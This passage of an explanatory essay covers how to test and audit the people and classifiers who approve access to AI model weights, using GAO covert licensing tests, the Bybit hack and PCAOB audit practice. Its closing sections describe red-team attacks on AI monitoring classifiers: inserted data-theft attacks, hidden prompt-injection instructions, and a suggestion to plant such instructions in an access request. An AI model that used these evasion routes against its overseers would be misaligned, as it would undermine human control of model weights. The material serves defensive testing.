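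The examiner had evidently read the application, but checked only whether it was complete, not whether it was true. NRC guidance listed 12 screening criteria with suggested checks, such as searching for the company online, but examiners could skip these checks if they saw no reason for suspicion. The state examiner said she would visit the company before granting a licence, so the investigators withdrew. She may not have suspected anything, since the state visited every new applicant.

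The investigators then altered the NRC licence to remove its quantity limit and faxed it to two sellers. Both agreed to supply the machines, and one offered twice as many as the investigators had asked for, with a bulk discount. A representative of one seller said his company didn't check licence terms with the NRC.

### Three empty premises

The NRC suspended this kind of licensing while it decided what to change. In 2008 it told examiners to stop presuming that applicants were honest and to visit any they didn't know. The investigators tested the new rules in 2015 with three more fictitious companies. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), they rented space for each one and left it unprepared, so that a careful examiner would refuse the licence.

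Two regulators did refuse. One asked detailed questions about the company's history and requested business documents that didn't exist. The day after the visit, its officials told the company they couldn't verify the radiation safety officer's work history, which the investigators had invented. The other wanted to see a working business with secure storage and asked how the company would get the radioactive source to its truck when the building had no garage door.

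The third regulator's official accepted written and spoken assurances that the company would build its facilities and hire staff after receiving the licence, then handed over the licence at the end of the visit. That state allowed reviewers to do this, according to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*, but the state's own analysis later found that the reviewer hadn't followed all its procedures. Issuing the licence that day also left no time for the kind of follow-up that had exposed the invented work history elsewhere.

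An auditor relying on paperwork would probably have trusted the wrong regulator. Of the three regulators, the one that licensed the bogus company used the longest application form, and the NRC had rated its performance satisfactory in every area. One of the two that refused had recently been under heightened oversight, partly because of problems with its licensing staff. Three cases are too few to show that the ratings were useless, but the regulator that failed had a satisfactory rating.

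The empty premises made the test easy for the approvers, so the one approval is more worrying than the two refusals are reassuring. A criminal planning to buy radioactive material could afford furniture and a storage container to make the premises look legitimate.

### Forged licences and the sellers who accepted them

With the licence from 2015, the investigators got one seller to agree to supply a radioactive source. They then altered a copy of the licence and got a second seller to agree to supply another. Together the two sources would have reached a more dangerous category, for which the rules require stricter checks. An access system has the same weakness if an engineer can get a narrow role from each of two approvers and combine the roles to copy a model. Neither approver would see anything wrong unless the screen listed the access the engineer already had.

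NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* says that in the next investigation, investigators made counterfeit licences from images they had found on the internet, and stresses that they didn't seek a genuine licence from a regulator. The exercise therefore tested how sellers verified licences and did not show whether examiners had improved. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that two American sellers accepted the forgeries, took payment and shipped the material. A third seller, based abroad, contacted the state regulator, which recognised the licence as fraudulent and called the FBI.

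| Test | Application | Visit | Seller's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, NRC | Approved after corrections | None | Two sellers accepted an altered licence |
| 2007, state regulator | Examiner asked for more information | Investigators withdrew before it | Not reached |
| 2015, two regulators | Both went on to a visit | Both refused | Not reached |
| 2015, third regulator | Went on to a visit | Official granted the licence | One seller accepted the real licence, another an altered copy |
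| 2022 report | Skipped | Skipped | Two sellers accepted a forgery; a third checked and exposed it |

Five of the six sellers in the table who received an altered or forged licence accepted it. They may not have broken any rule, because the NRC let sellers rely on a copy of the licence for these quantities. The third seller in the last test did more than the rules required and lost a sale as a result. More training for sellers would therefore not fix the main problem, which is that the rule doesn't require them to check with the regulator.

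The regulators changed how they approve applications after the 2015 tests. The state revoked the bogus company's licence, and the NRC held training sessions and asked regulators to assess their own visits. In 2019 the NRC updated its guidance to require regulators to visit every unknown applicant in person and ask about security. GAO closed one of its three 2016 recommendations as a result. The later exercise skipped the visits, so it didn't test whether the new guidance works.

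The sellers' checks have changed much less. A proposed rule would have made sellers verify these licences with the regulator or through an online system, but it failed in March 2024 when the NRC's commissioners split two to two. The recommendation to require this verification and another to add these smaller quantities to the national tracking system were both still open in March 2026. According to GAO, the NRC had also postponed work on making licences harder to forge and expected to finish it in early 2027.

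In its reply to the 2022 findings, the NRC argued that the investigators had focused on the damage a dirty bomb could do without properly considering how likely an attack was. It may be right about the overall risk. But investigators first got sellers to accept an altered licence in 2007, and 19 years later the rules still don't require a phone call that would expose one. A company should therefore decide before an exercise who has to respond to the findings, and by when.

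### An ethics board that approved a fictitious device

In the United States, an ethics board must approve many medical studies on people before they start. Each board must have at least five members, so it resembles a large quorum. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told a House subcommittee that investigators had made up a device for surgeons to implant in women to help them heal after an operation. The investigators sent a vague plan for testing it to three independent boards.

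One board asked for minor edits, including a consent form that a ten-year-old could read, and then approved the study unanimously. It described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". The board had believed a false claim that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the device for sale, though a search of the FDA's online database would have cast doubt on the claim. It had also seen no results from the animal tests mentioned in the plan.

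The other two boards asked so many questions that the investigators gave up. An employee of one later called the plan "junk", and a member of the other called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

The investigators had looked for boards with less burdensome paperwork than others, as a dishonest company might, so the result doesn't mean that a third of all boards would approve such a study. Three boards would be far too few to estimate that rate even if they had been chosen at random. The test does show that a company could seek out a lenient board, just as a requester can pick the most lenient of eight colleagues.

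The unanimous vote also shows that a large quorum adds little when its members all rely on the same statement. If nobody looks up the FDA clearance, five approvers protect against that lie no better than one. A company could avoid this by making each approver responsible for verifying a different fact.

An earlier approval can also make a later one easier to get. The investigators had persuaded the Department of Health and Human Services to accept the fictitious company's pledge to follow research ethics rules, and they put the resulting approval number on the company's website. The department didn't verify the information in such applications, and three employees handled about 600 filings a month. Yet representatives of one of the boards that rejected the study said the number had made the company look credible. An approver of weight requests might trust a request too much because the requester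 has an employee number or was granted access before.

### Several signatures on a false display

On 21 February 2025, hackers stole nearly $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that needed signatures from at least three people. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the hackers had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, which provided the web page where the signers reviewed transactions. They altered the page so that it behaved normally except when Bybit's signers used it. The signers saw a routine transfer to the intended destination, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, but their signatures gave the hackers control of the wallet.

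If three approvers each catch 80% of bad requests and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss 0.8% of bad requests (0.2³). That calculation can fail if they rely on the same false display, because it shows all of them a request they would be right to approve.

The signers had some chance to notice. Many people who sign such transactions use a separate hardware device, whose screen can show what they are really signing. But Rivas and colleagues found that the real and false versions looked very similar and were in a format that is hard for people to read, and that Bybit had made a similar legitimate transaction before. They still criticise the signers for trusting the web page. It seems fairer to put most of the blame on a system that relied on people comparing long strings of characters.

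Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends a second check with different software on a separate, secure computer. Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service could also have compared each transaction with preset rules. For model weights, the approver could open a second page, run by another team, that reads the permissions directly from the system about to grant them. If the page took its text from the original request form instead, it could show the same false information.

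### Drills for people who sign

Cryptocurrency groups have published several kinds of drill for signers. Shortly after the Bybit theft, the security company OpenZeppelin proposed one for Arbitrum, a blockchain network whose 12-member security council can make immediate changes if nine members agree. OpenZeppelin's *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations* suggested that candidates sign a transaction on a test network, verify its data and explain what a proposed transaction would do. It advised against standardised exams, partly because candidates could share the answers.

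The Security Alliance, an industry group, has since drafted a broader standard for projects that need several signatures. Under it, signers should learn to verify transactions and pass a practical assessment before they can sign, then take refresher training every year. According to its own *Starting Auditor Accreditations and Protocol Assessments*, the group tried out its standards with more than 25 projects before moving to active certification.

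These open tests of skill can identify a signer who doesn't know how to read a transaction, but a signer who knows how may still not bother during routine work. Similarly, code reviewers missed a flaw that they could find once told to look.

Other drills rehearse an emergency. A version of the Security Alliance's standard calls for projects to practise reaching and coordinating signers during a simulated crisis. In *Introducing the Security Alliance Wargames Drill Scenario Template*, Patka and Nabben (2024) released a version of the group's exercises that teams could run themselves, after the group had run free exercises for over a year. Tenderly's *Mission-Ready* describes how teams respond to simulated attacks on a test copy of the network, where no real money is at risk.

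Emergency drills reward signers for acting fast, which could make them less careful if they never practise refusing. Organisers could fix this by including a transaction whose real effect doesn't match its description and recording who notices. An AI company could run the same test on a separate copy of its approval system.

### Who authorises an exercise and when it stops

Before anyone contacts an approver, a senior person who isn't being tested should authorise the exercise in writing. The document should name the team, the systems, the dates and the permitted methods. GAO's investigators had requests from Congress and followed published standards for federal investigations. A company also needs permission from any outside firm the exercise involves, such as a cloud provider, because it can't consent on another firm's behalf.

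Few people should know about the exercise, but at least one of them must always be reachable. The foreign seller's call led the state regulator to alert the FBI, which contacted GAO, and GAO then abandoned the purchase. If nobody had been able to confirm the exercise, agents might have spent weeks searching for a nonexistent terrorist.

The scope of an exercise determines what its result means. In 2007 and 2022, the investigators used only publicly available information, so their success shows what an outsider could do without inside help. An AI company should also test what somebody with an ordinary employee's knowledge could do, since anyone who can request access to weights has at least that much. The scope should rule out threats, bribes, approaches to people's families, and stories about illness or personal emergencies. These could do lasting harm to a colleague who has done nothing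 wrong, even though a real attacker might use them.

The team should write down its stop conditions before the exercise starts, when nobody is yet tempted to carry on. In 2007 the investigators decided not to buy anything, partly because they had nowhere safe to store radioactive material. In the later exercise they dropped a plan to test customs checks on imports because the available purchases would either have bypassed customs or used a shipper they hadn't vetted. They inspected each shipment and refused delivery, so the material never left the control of the seller or shipper. In an exercise involving weights, an interlock should provide the same protection. The team should also stop if a real incident begins, the interlock fails or an approver becomes distressed.

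An exercise can also draw in outsiders by accident. During the ethics investigation, GAO advertised a fake ethics board, and a real company sent it plans for a study involving invasive surgery. The investigators replied that they couldn't help, and they destroyed the documents, Kutz reported.

The people being tested need protection too. The published accounts don't name the ethics boards or the official who licensed the empty premises. An approver who is deceived by a trained team with weeks to prepare has shown less carelessness than one who misses a plain fault in a seeded request, and her employer shouldn't punish her for it. Managers should tell everyone this beforehand.

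If the team finds a serious weakness, it should report it that day to whoever can fix it, even if this ends the exercise early. The official granted the fictitious company its licence in August 2015, but the NRC did not learn of it until October. The full report can wait, and its public version can omit details that would help an attacker, as the 2022 report did.

### Scoring each stage

A verdict of "passed" or "failed" wastes most of what an exercise can teach. Suppose that a company makes ten attempts to get improper access to weights. These figures are invented:

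| Stage | Attempts that reached it | Attempts it stopped | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approver | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Second approver | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Administrator who issues access | 3 | 0 | 0% |

If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the shares in the last column, the share of attempts that get through the whole chain is:

(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃) = 0.4 × 0.75 × 1 = 30%

The second approver stopped a smaller share of attempts than the first, but that doesn't prove she was less careful. She saw only four, all convincing enough to get past her colleague. To test her fairly, the team can start some attempts at her stage, with the first approver's secret cooperation. Investigators did something similar when they used counterfeit licences to test sellers without first having to deceive an examiner.

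Most companies will manage only one or two exercises a year, which is too few to estimate these rates with any precision. Seeded requests are better for that. A single successful exercise proves that the chain can fail and shows where. If the exercise fails, the company learns only that this team's plan didn't work. The exercise report should record how far each attempt got, who stopped it and why, and how long it took for anyone to alert the security team.

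The report should also list each false claim and whether anyone challenged it. The two ethics boards that turned down the fictitious device deserve credit for recognising a dangerous study. But none of the three boards questioned the researcher's forged medical licence or invented career, and a report that recorded only their decisions would have omitted this.

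## What evidence an auditor of model weight access should demand

An outside auditor has to judge a company's approvers from whatever the company lets her see. Financial auditors have a similar problem. Companies rely on managers to review figures that someone else prepared, and a signature doesn't show that the manager read them.

### How financial auditors check a reviewer

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for auditing companies on US stock markets. Its standard on internal controls, *AS 2201*, requires an auditor to find out whether a control operates as designed and whether the person performing it has the authority and competence to do so. The standard ranks four kinds of test from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control, which means repeating the reviewer's work and comparing the results.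 Asking alone is never enough, and a riskier control needs more evidence.

Auditors often stop before testing how reviewers decide whether access is reasonable. The case most like weight access is in a PCAOB (2026) report on the accounting firm KPMG. One of KPMG's clients held customers' assets behind passwords stored on mobile devices, and kept recovery information under lock in case the devices failed. KPMG chose to test the control over access to that information. The inspectors found that KPMG had not evaluated how the client's reviewers judged whether the access granted, including its duration, was reasonable. KPMG had also not tested any controls over the accuracy and completeness of the reports those reviewers used. An auditor who only confirms that each grant of weight access has an approval would make the same mistake.

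At another client, KPMG tested the approval of software changes without evaluating how the approver decided that staff had tested the changes properly. It also tested a manager's comparison of spending with the budget, but not how she investigated the differences. The PCAOB's report on PwC (2026) describes similar failures at two more companies. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) adds a case in which the auditor overlooked that the reviewer had incomplete information and might therefore have missed an error even if diligent.

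These findings suggest questions for an approver of weight requests, although they are criticisms of the auditors and the companies' own reviewers may have been careful. The auditor can ask her what would make her refuse a request, what she looks at before deciding, and what she did about the last request that seemed odd, then compare her answers with the log. For example, she may say she always reads the project record when the log shows that she opened it twice in a year.

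### What the US government's security catalogue adds

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue that government agencies and many companies use, includes a two-person rule. The rule, which myctrl.tools reproduces in *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, requires two authorised people to approve whichever actions the organisation selects. The entry suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. Rotation would also stop a requester from always going to the same lenient colleague.

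A companion guide from NIST (2022) says that assessors can assess such controls by examining documents, interviewing people, or testing. NIST defines testing as exercising an activity or mechanism under specified conditions and comparing what happens with what should happen. Because NIST counts protective actions that involve people as activities, planting a deliberately bad request fits the definition well.

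An assessor could file a request, leave out the second approval, and confirm that the software refuses access. This is a sensible test of whether the company enforces its rule, but it doesn't show whether approvers scrutinize requests. An audit report that describes dual authorization as "tested" should therefore specify whether the assessor tested the software or the approvers.

### What AI companies have promised

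The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since revised, came close to promising a test of the people who approve access. It expected a sample-based audit of whether security controls worked in practice, and regular attacks by independent experts (Anthropic, 2024). It also cited outside guidance, including a RAND report on securing model weights. But an auditor could satisfy the sampling requirement merely by confirming that a second person had approved each grant of access in the sample.

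In 2025, Anthropic reported that outside auditors had examined the initial design of its new security controls and suggested improvements. The company also listed several certifications and said it simulated attacks on itself to find weaknesses. It didn't say whether any of this work measured how carefully people review requests for access to model weights. A company could satisfy the looser wording in OpenAI's and Google's frameworks even if its approvers approved every request.

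Anthropic has published a catch rate for people who approve coding commands, but its 2025 security report gives none for people who approve access to model weights. This is odd because a mistake with weights could do much more damage.

The outside evaluators who began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026 could measure that rate if their agreements let them examine weight access. Regulators and customers should ask whether they do. Outsiders have been allowed to attack internal defences before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal security systems and its monitoring of AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

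### Six kinds of evidence to request

The table lists the evidence from weakest to strongest. A company can stage any of it, though this gets harder further down.

| Evidence | What it can prove | How a company could stage it | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records of requests and access, including emergencies | Whether access followed the rule | Leave out a storage system or an emergency route | Any access to weights that matches neither an approval nor a listed exception |
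| A random sample of requests that the auditor decides again | Whether the approvals were reasonable | Add justifications afterwards | Approvals the auditor would have refused or narrowed, or requests nobody could judge from the screen |
| Signs of engagement, such as opened records and review times | That some approvers can't have read what they approved | Tell approvers to click every link and wait | Many approvals that were too fast, or that needed a record nobody opened |
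| The company's own seeded requests, with matched controls and intervals | Whether approvers catch faults that the company chose | Write easy tests, or report only the good rounds | A catch rate clearly below a target set beforehand, or controls refused almost as often |
| Seeded requests that the auditor designs | Whether approvers catch faults that the company didn't choose | Warn approvers that an audit is under way | The same, or a score far below the company's own |
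| A covert exercise | Whether a well-prepared attacker can get through the whole chain | Forbid every method likely to work | Improper access that no later safeguard would have stopped |

For the records, the auditor should start from the storage systems and work back to the approval log. If she starts from the log, she will never find access that nobody requested. She needs a list of every occasion on which a person or program read the weights, including copies that other companies hold. (Anthropic requires such partners to have their own approval controls.)

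Auditors should look especially closely at emergency access, because staff usually get in first and explain later. NIST acknowledges in its entry on dual authorization that waiting for a second person can be risky when public safety needs an immediate response. Reading model weights is very rarely that urgent, so if a company has an emergency every week, some staff are probably using emergency access to avoid asking for approval.

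The PCAOB ranks re-performance as the strongest test, but it works less well for approvals of access to weights. A careful approver and one who approves requests without reading them will both approve a proper request, so the auditor will agree with both. She can still learn whether the approval screen showed enough information to judge the request, and whether approvers tend to grant more access than the task needs. For a fair test, she should see what the approver saw at the time, with the decision hidden. She should also choose the sample herself, as PCAOB inspectors do when they select audits.

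An auditor should question good scores on a company's own planted tests as closely as bad ones. According to the PCAOB's staff update, 26% of the inspected audits by the four largest US firms lacked enough evidence for their conclusions in 2023, and 20% did in 2024. The share then fell sharply again. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that luck explains the latest improvement at 1 in 14,000, and concludes that something specific must have changed, perhaps the audits, the inspections or the regulator's attitude. If an AI company's catch rate climbs from 60% to 95% over a few hundred tests, its auditor can likewise rule out luck but still not know whether the approvers improved or the tests got easier. She should therefore read every planted request, including those from rounds the company abandoned.

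The auditor's own planted requests avoid that problem only if approvers don't know when to expect them. For this reason, the PCAOB tells auditors to vary the timing and type of their tests from year to year. She should spread the requests over several months and tell as few people at the company as possible. If the company scores much better in the month of the audit than in its own tests during the rest of the year, somebody has probably warned the approvers.

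A covert exercise needs the authorisation and stop conditions described earlier. The auditor should also publish which methods the company allowed. If the company banned phone calls, the exercise provides evidence only about written requests.

### A worked example

Suppose that a company has twelve approvers, any one of whom can approve a request for weights. It received 500 genuine requests last year. It says that the approval rule protects against an attacker with a stolen account, and it agreed with the auditor beforehand that approvers should catch at least 80% of seeded requests, whether the fault is easy or hard to find. The auditor will pass them on a grade of difficulty only if the whole 95% interval lies above 80%, and fail them only if the whole interval lies below it. Anything else is inconclusive. She collects the following evidence, all of it invented:

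| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Records | 497 periods of access to weights: 485 match an approved request, nine used the emergency route, three match nothing |
| Requests decided again | Of 60 approvals, the auditor would have granted 57 unchanged and narrowed three |
| Engagement | Approvers opened the project record before 35% of their approvals |
| Company's seeded requests, over two years | Approvers caught 36 of 40 and refused 2 of 40 matched controls |
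| Auditor's seeded requests | Approvers caught 11 of 12 with a fault visible in the request, and 4 of 12 with a fault visible only in the project record; they refused 1 of 24 matched controls |
| Covert exercise | Approvers refused two attempts; a third, through the emergency route, would have succeeded without the interlock |

The three unmatched periods come from an unlisted automated job with standing access. That is a worrying fault in the company's records, but it isn't evidence about the approvers.

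Nearly all the requests were proper, so the 57 unchanged approvals aren't evidence about the approvers either. The sample could also easily miss a real attack. If two of the 485 approved requests had been attempted thefts, a random sample of 60 would have had only a 23% chance of including at least one.

The company's approvers caught 36 of 40 planted requests, or 90%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 76% to 97%, so the true rate could be below the target. When the auditor reads the 40 requests, she finds that 34 had a fault visible in the request itself. Approvers caught 33 of those, but only three of the six that required them to open the project record. The 90% therefore depends heavily on how many easy requests the company chose to plant.

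In her own test, the auditor sends each approver one request of each kind, and the approvers catch 11 of the 12 visible faults. That sample is too small for them to pass by itself, since the interval runs from 62% to almost 100%. After checking that the company's visible faults were fair and that nobody had leaked them, she combines the two sets. Approvers caught 44 of the 46 faults, which gives an interval of 85% to 99%, so they pass the test for visible faults.

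The approvers caught only four of the 12 faults in project records. The confidence interval for their catch rate is 10% to 65%, entirely below 80%, so they fail on this grade. A dozen tests is a small number, but under PCAOB rules it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control doesn't work than to conclude that it does. The log shows that the approver never opened the record in seven of the eight misses, which explains the failure.

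For the third attempt in the covert exercise, the team used an employee's account, with his permission, to declare an emergency on a Saturday. No approver had to consent, and nobody reviewed the declaration until Wednesday, which would have given a real thief four days to act.

The auditor could reasonably write:

> Nearly all access to model weights followed the company's approval rule. Approvers reliably noticed faults visible in a request, but missed most faults that they could find only by checking the project record. An attacker with a stolen account could write a request with only the harder-to-find faults, or declare an emergency and avoid approval for several days. The auditor therefore concludes that the control was not effective against such an attacker. She did not test whether it would stop an approver who helps a thief.

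Under the PCAOB's standard, the severity of a weakness depends on how likely the control is to fail and how much harm could follow, not on whether the harm has already happened, so the company can't defend the approval control by saying that nobody stole anything. It could make a better argument by pointing to another safeguard, such as a limit on how fast data can leave the storage systems. If the auditor tested that limit and found that it would stop a theft, she might conclude that the weights were reasonably safe, but she wouldn't change her opinion of the approval control.

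A more lenient auditor might call the control partly effective, since it would stop a clumsy thief. That seems defensible as long as she reports the two grades separately. The catch rate across all 24 of the auditor's requests is 63%, but that figure alone doesn't show what the approvers did well or why they failed.

### Objections from the company

A company may object that a published audit would tell thieves where to attack. The usual answer is to let the auditor see everything and publish less. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a study of the risks from AI agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerns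 one of Anthropic's risk reports, drew on a version of that report containing five passages that the public version lacks. METR tried to mark any conclusion that relied on private evidence.

Readers have to trust METR, but they learn more this way than from a redaction alone. For instance, an auditor who had read the caveats Anthropic redacted in August 2026 could have told the public whether they mattered without revealing the details.

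For weight access, the public version of the report could give the number of tests, the catch rate and the interval for each grade, but leave out the planted faults, the approvers' names and the design of the screen. A very low catch rate might encourage thieves, so the company should have a few months to fix the problem before the auditor publishes. The company should not be allowed to withhold evidence from the auditor. Under PCAOB rules, an auditor whose client has restricted her work must either state that she can't reach an opinion or resign. An AI company's auditor should do the same if the company won't show her the emergency access records.

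A more serious objection is that a failed interlock during a live test could give real access to weights. If the company has to test on a separate copy of the approval system instead, the auditor should describe the result as a measure of what approvers can do, and give no opinion on what they do in their routine work.

Companies will also complain about the work involved, as they do in financial auditing. *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt, 2020) describes 32 interviews with finance staff at eight public companies and with their auditors. The finance staff felt that auditors wanted them to write down every detail of how they had reached a judgement. They said each new document led to more questions, which required more documents, and they saw little improvement in the reviews themselves. They had an interest in saying so, and a foundation affiliated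 with an association of financial executives supported the study. Still, most of those interviewed thought that the law requiring these audits had improved financial reporting.

The complaint is plausible, and an auditor of weight access could easily create the same problem by demanding a written rationale for every approval. Approvers would soon paste in the same paragraph each time. Planted requests can reduce the paperwork, because an auditor who knows that approvers catch bad requests doesn't need a rationale for each good one. In the example, the auditor's 48 planted requests and controls would take the approvers eight hours in total, at ten minutes each. Writing the requests and securing the interlock would take the testers much longer, perhaps several weeks a year. That is a lot for a small company, but it is a modest expense for protecting a model that cost far more to train.

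### What to do after a poor result

The right remedy depends on why approvers missed the bad requests. In the example, they didn't open the project record, so the company could show the relevant lines next to the role the engineer requested. A reminder to read more carefully would be easier but would probably help less.

If approvers are rushing because they have too many requests, the company should ask why so many people need the weights. An engineer investigating garbled text could use a tool that reads the weights and returns only the error report. If tools like this replaced 400 of the 500 requests, approvers could spend five times as long on each of the rest. The remaining requests would also be the unusual ones, which benefit most from a person's judgement.

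A program can catch some faults without a person. For example, it can compare the models that a role gives access to with the models listed for the project, and reliably refuse any mismatch at any hour. This check depends on the project records being accurate and on attackers being unable to edit them. The company should therefore plant a few requests whose project records somebody has recently changed, to see whether the program or the approver detects the change.

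The most thorough remedy is to remove human access, so that only approved software can read the weights. There would then be no access requests to scrutinize, but anyone who could change the software could still reach the weights. The PCAOB found a similar problem when it inspected KPMG. KPMG had tested an automated control that used data from a computer system, but had not properly tested how the client approved changes to that system. The inspectors concluded that, because of this, its test of the automated control was also insufficient. A company that removes human access should instead plant bad code changes to test its code reviewers, since they approve the changes that could expose the weights.

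Until these changes are ready, the company can require a second approver from another team and have the security team phone anyone who declares an emergency. The auditor should test again with new requests once staff are used to the new arrangement.

### Replacing approvers with classifiers

Anthropic's experiment with coding commands makes a strong case for automated approvers. Its classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did, and Anthropic reports that the classifier did equally well however long the session lasted. Automated review is also getting closer to the weights. In a 2025 passage about repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure, Anthropic said it used Claude to help review routine code changes.

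PCAOB rules generally treat an automated control as less risky than a person, provided the controls over the surrounding software work. An auditor should still ask for a classifier's catch rate and false rejection rate, as she would for a human approver. She also has to make sure its developers haven't trained it on the test requests.

Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shows one way to do this. In a two-week trial, Apollo inserted artificial attacks, including attempts to steal data, into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier meant to catch them, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protected. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed,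 but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This figure includes the attacks that Anthropic had studied, so it may flatter the classifier. If the unseen attacks also started with a 12% miss rate, the new rate for them would be:

0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02 = 7.8%

The difference is small and could be due to rounding, so the improvement seems to be real. But an auditor should ask for the result on the unseen attacks alone, and for the number of harmless actions the stronger classifier blocks, which the account of Apollo's trial doesn't give. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use, since Apollo designed its attacks to find failures. A thief would do the same, so the 7% is more relevant to weight access than a figure from ordinary use would be, although coding sessions are a different task.

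An attacker can also hide instructions to the classifier in the text it reads. Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to try hidden instructions on its coding tool, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, so they are weaker evidence than 720 different attacks would be. Even with the checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop and the test is little evidence of how well it works. An auditor should put hidden instructions in the justification field of an access request, where a thief would put them.

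Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and granting access to weights surely counts as one. But just adding a person after the classifier may achieve little, since the testers in the coding experiment approved almost every dangerous command the classifier had let through. The person should therefore do something the classifier can't, such as phoning the engineer to confirm she made the request.

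The company also has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the classifier's model or instructions. Such a change can alter how the classifier decides every request, whereas twelve human approvers rarely all change their habits at once.
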